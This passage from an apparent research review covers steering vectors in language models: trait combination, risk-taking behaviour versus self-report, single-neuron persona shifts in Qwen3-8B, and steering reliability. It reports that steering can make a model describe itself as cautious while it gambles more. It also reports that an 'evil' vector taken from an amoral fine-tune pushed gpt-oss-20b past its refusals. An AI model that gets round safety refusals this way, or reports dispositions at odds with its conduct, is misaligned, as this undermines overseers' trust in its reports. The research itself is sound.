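| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Addition therefore produced both traits in only 29% of the pairs where it had to bring out both. Some of these failures come from the traits rather than the vectors, because a reply can hardly be somber and humorous at once. Each vector also had a strength of 2.5, the highest in the experiment, and the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either. Comparing each trait's score with the highest it reached alone also makes a drop more likely. Lower strengths might have combined better, but a developer would have to test that for each pair.

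A steering vector that changes behavior as intended may still not represent the concept it is named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to decompose steering vectors into features and checked whether the intended concept's feature was among the top 20. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, it was there at most 0.4% of the time. This may be partly due to the autoencoders, whose features are only an approximate inventory of what the model represents.

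Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but his experiments show that a vector's effect at one strength doesn't establish its meaning. A developer who has tested a vector at strength 1 doesn't yet know what it does at strength 2. Ten vectors that each work alone also form 45 pairs, any of which might not work together.

### What a steered model says and what it does

A vector for risk-taking could make a model take more risks, or only make it describe itself as a risk-taker. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested for both effects in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

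They measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In one, the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon. In both, going further can bring a larger reward or a loss. They measured self-description with a Big Five questionnaire and with DOSPERT, a questionnaire about how willing a person is to do various risky things. They applied each vector to the same layers at the same strength whether the model was answering a questionnaire or playing a game.

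The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families. The first used task instructions to take or avoid risk in the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". The second used the model's own choices instead of instructions, contrasting games in which it tended to turn over many cards with games in which it tended to turn over few. The third used descriptions of a risk-taking person, and the fourth used Big Five profiles that never mention risk. Most of the vectors were mean differences at the last prompt token.

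For comparison, Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model with eight random directions. The table gives effects in standard deviations of the random effects. A vector passed a test if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Behavioural tests passed | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-description |
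|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of a person changed how the model described itself in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't change its behaviour in any. One of the vectors was built with Chen and colleagues' method, which averages over the model's own replies, so the choice of token position doesn't explain the failure. Raising the strength to eight times the main setting didn't change behaviour either.

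Task instructions moved both, which makes them look like an exception, but telling a model to flip as many cards as possible also tells it to choose a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including wording, quantities and answer formats, and removed them from the steering vectors with the kind of projection that Malik and ElSherief applied to activations. This left 32% of the effect on behaviour for task instructions and 74% for the model's own choices. The test may be too strict, because choosing a larger number is part of taking a risk in these games, but it shows that the original effect was poor evidence of a general disposition.

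The vectors from the model's own choices don't represent a general disposition to take risks either. They kept only 7% of their effect when tested on the other game, so a vector that makes a model turn over more cards hardly makes it pump a balloon more often. None of the nine methods found a direction for general risk-taking.

The directions that change behaviour and those that change self-description are nearly perpendicular. When the researchers removed one group's directions from the other group's vectors, the vectors kept 92 to 102% of their effect. Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a behaviour vector $\hat B$ with a self-description vector $\hat S$:

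$$v = (1 - \beta)\,\hat B + s\,\beta\,\hat S, \qquad s = \pm 1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between them, and they rescaled the result. With $s = 1$, behaviour and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With $s = -1$, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Addition worked here much as the linear picture predicts, and it can make a model describe itself as more cautious while it gambles more.

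The failure may come from the assumption that a described character will act as described, rather than from the trait vectors. When Kocielnik and colleagues used prompts instead of steering, the methods ranked in a similar order. If describing a daredevil in the prompt also changes questionnaire answers more than play in the card game, then a vector that does the same is a faithful summary of that prompt.

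Self-description and conduct are harder to separate for other traits. Giving harmful advice is itself harmful conduct, and capping along the Assistant Axis made such replies much rarer. In the risk experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues tested one trait and read single decisions from the probabilities of answer tokens, so the results don't show how a steered agent would behave over a long task. But they are a reason for caution about any trait that a model acts on outside the reply in which it describes itself.

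Self-reports can also change while the intervention stays the same. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked them about states resembling emotions. When the prompt included example answers from a different intervention, the models' reports shifted towards those answers.

### A new identity from one neuron

Steering a single neuron can change how a model introduces itself. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* is a website that catalogues the effects of steering with each of the model's 442,368 multi-layer perceptron neurons, one at a time. Each push adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it, scaled to $\alpha$ times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. The model then answers "Who are you?". Without steering, it says that it is Qwen, a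 language model developed by Alibaba Cloud.

The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%). With one neuron in layer 7, it said it was a smallpox virus.

These pushes are very strong. The procedure starts at $\alpha = 1.25$ and, if the reply is incoherent, tries lower strengths down to 0.5. Even the weakest push is half the typical length of the residual stream, while Gilg and colleagues controlled choices with pushes of 6% of that length. The numbers are also uncertain, because they come from a single prompt and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies without any human check. About a third of replies under strong pushes change when the same input is processed in a different batch. In the site's rerun of 580 clear personas in three different batch arrangements, 536 reproduced.

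At a rough base rate of 3.9%, someone who tried 50 of these pushes could expect about two to give the model another identity, even without looking for a persona. A changed self-introduction is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents a persona. It is stronger evidence if the researcher predicted the identity in advance, because very few arbitrary neurons would turn Qwen into a specific character, such as a retired lighthouse keeper. The character should also persist across other questions and affect choices as well as descriptions.

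Lu and colleagues' identity tests fall between these cases. The invented occupations matched the role prompts, so a random disturbance is a less likely explanation for them, but the mystical voices at high strengths had no similar match to the prompts.

### Other models and other inputs

Doubts about the reliability of steering predate the current work on personas. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B on a large collection of questions about model behaviour. The size of the effect varied greatly between questions, and on a significant share of them the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up thesis, notes that part of the variation came from models preferring particular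 answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training data was balanced.

An average hides such failures. If a vector's effects on individual inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the vector works on average but has the opposite of the intended effect on about a quarter of the inputs.

Tan and colleagues also added system or user instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour. The vectors' effects were consistently smaller with these instructions, and for several concepts the vectors failed to generalise across reasonable changes to the prompt. Personas pose a similar problem, since a persona prompt is also an added instruction.

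Steerability correlated strongly between the two models, so it seemed to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tests this on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b (an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI), by applying one version of Chen and colleagues' recipe to a larger set of 53 traits.

A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. A trait is natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds at most 10 points. It is steerable if its unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if its unsteered score is low and steering barely changes it, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to build a vector. The table counts traits in each category.

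| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agents (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil", for which the standard recipe produced no vector. The recipe otherwise carries over, and the two models' results are similar for clinicians and agents. On general traits, however, steering raised scores by an average of 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss, so a developer has to search for it again in each model.

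Steering most strongly affected exaggerated or unwanted styles such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. The paper infers that post-training turns some traits into defaults and that steering acts on deviations from them. The defaults match what developers presumably want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones.

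The scoring alone could produce much of this pattern. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it counts as natural however well its vector works. The unsteered score alone predicted the final category for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss, which suggests that the categories reflect the models' defaults more than the vectors. Subtracting the vectors would be a better test of natural traits, but the paper didn't do this systematically. Subtracting *PERSONA*'s dependability vector lowered that trait's score, so a default trait can have a working vector.

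Researchers can find a vector even for a trait that a model refuses to express. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil replies needed to extract a vector for evil, so the researchers took one from a version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised its score for evil to as much as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for that mean on a scale from 0 to 100, so most replies were probably either thoroughly evil or not evil at all. In some of the remaining refusals, the model's written reasoning moved towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy. A vector can thus push a reasoning model towards a character without fully controlling its replies.

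These results need a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which the paper doesn't include. gpt-oss-20b also judged its own replies. Its scores were similar to GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on a third model, but that check covered only three traits and couldn't show whether gpt-oss-20b is biased towards its own writing.

One way to anticipate failures is to look at the activation differences before averaging them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences for individual examples point in similar directions. If the $n$ differences $\delta_i$ all have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is $c$, the squared length of their mean is

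$$\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c,$$

which approaches $c$ as $n$ grows. For differences of length 1, this is also the share $\rho$ from the section on fine-tuning, so with 200 examples and $c = 0.1$ the vector captures only about 10% of the squared change. Researchers already have these differences when they build the vector, so they could report $c$ for every trait and persona at almost no cost.
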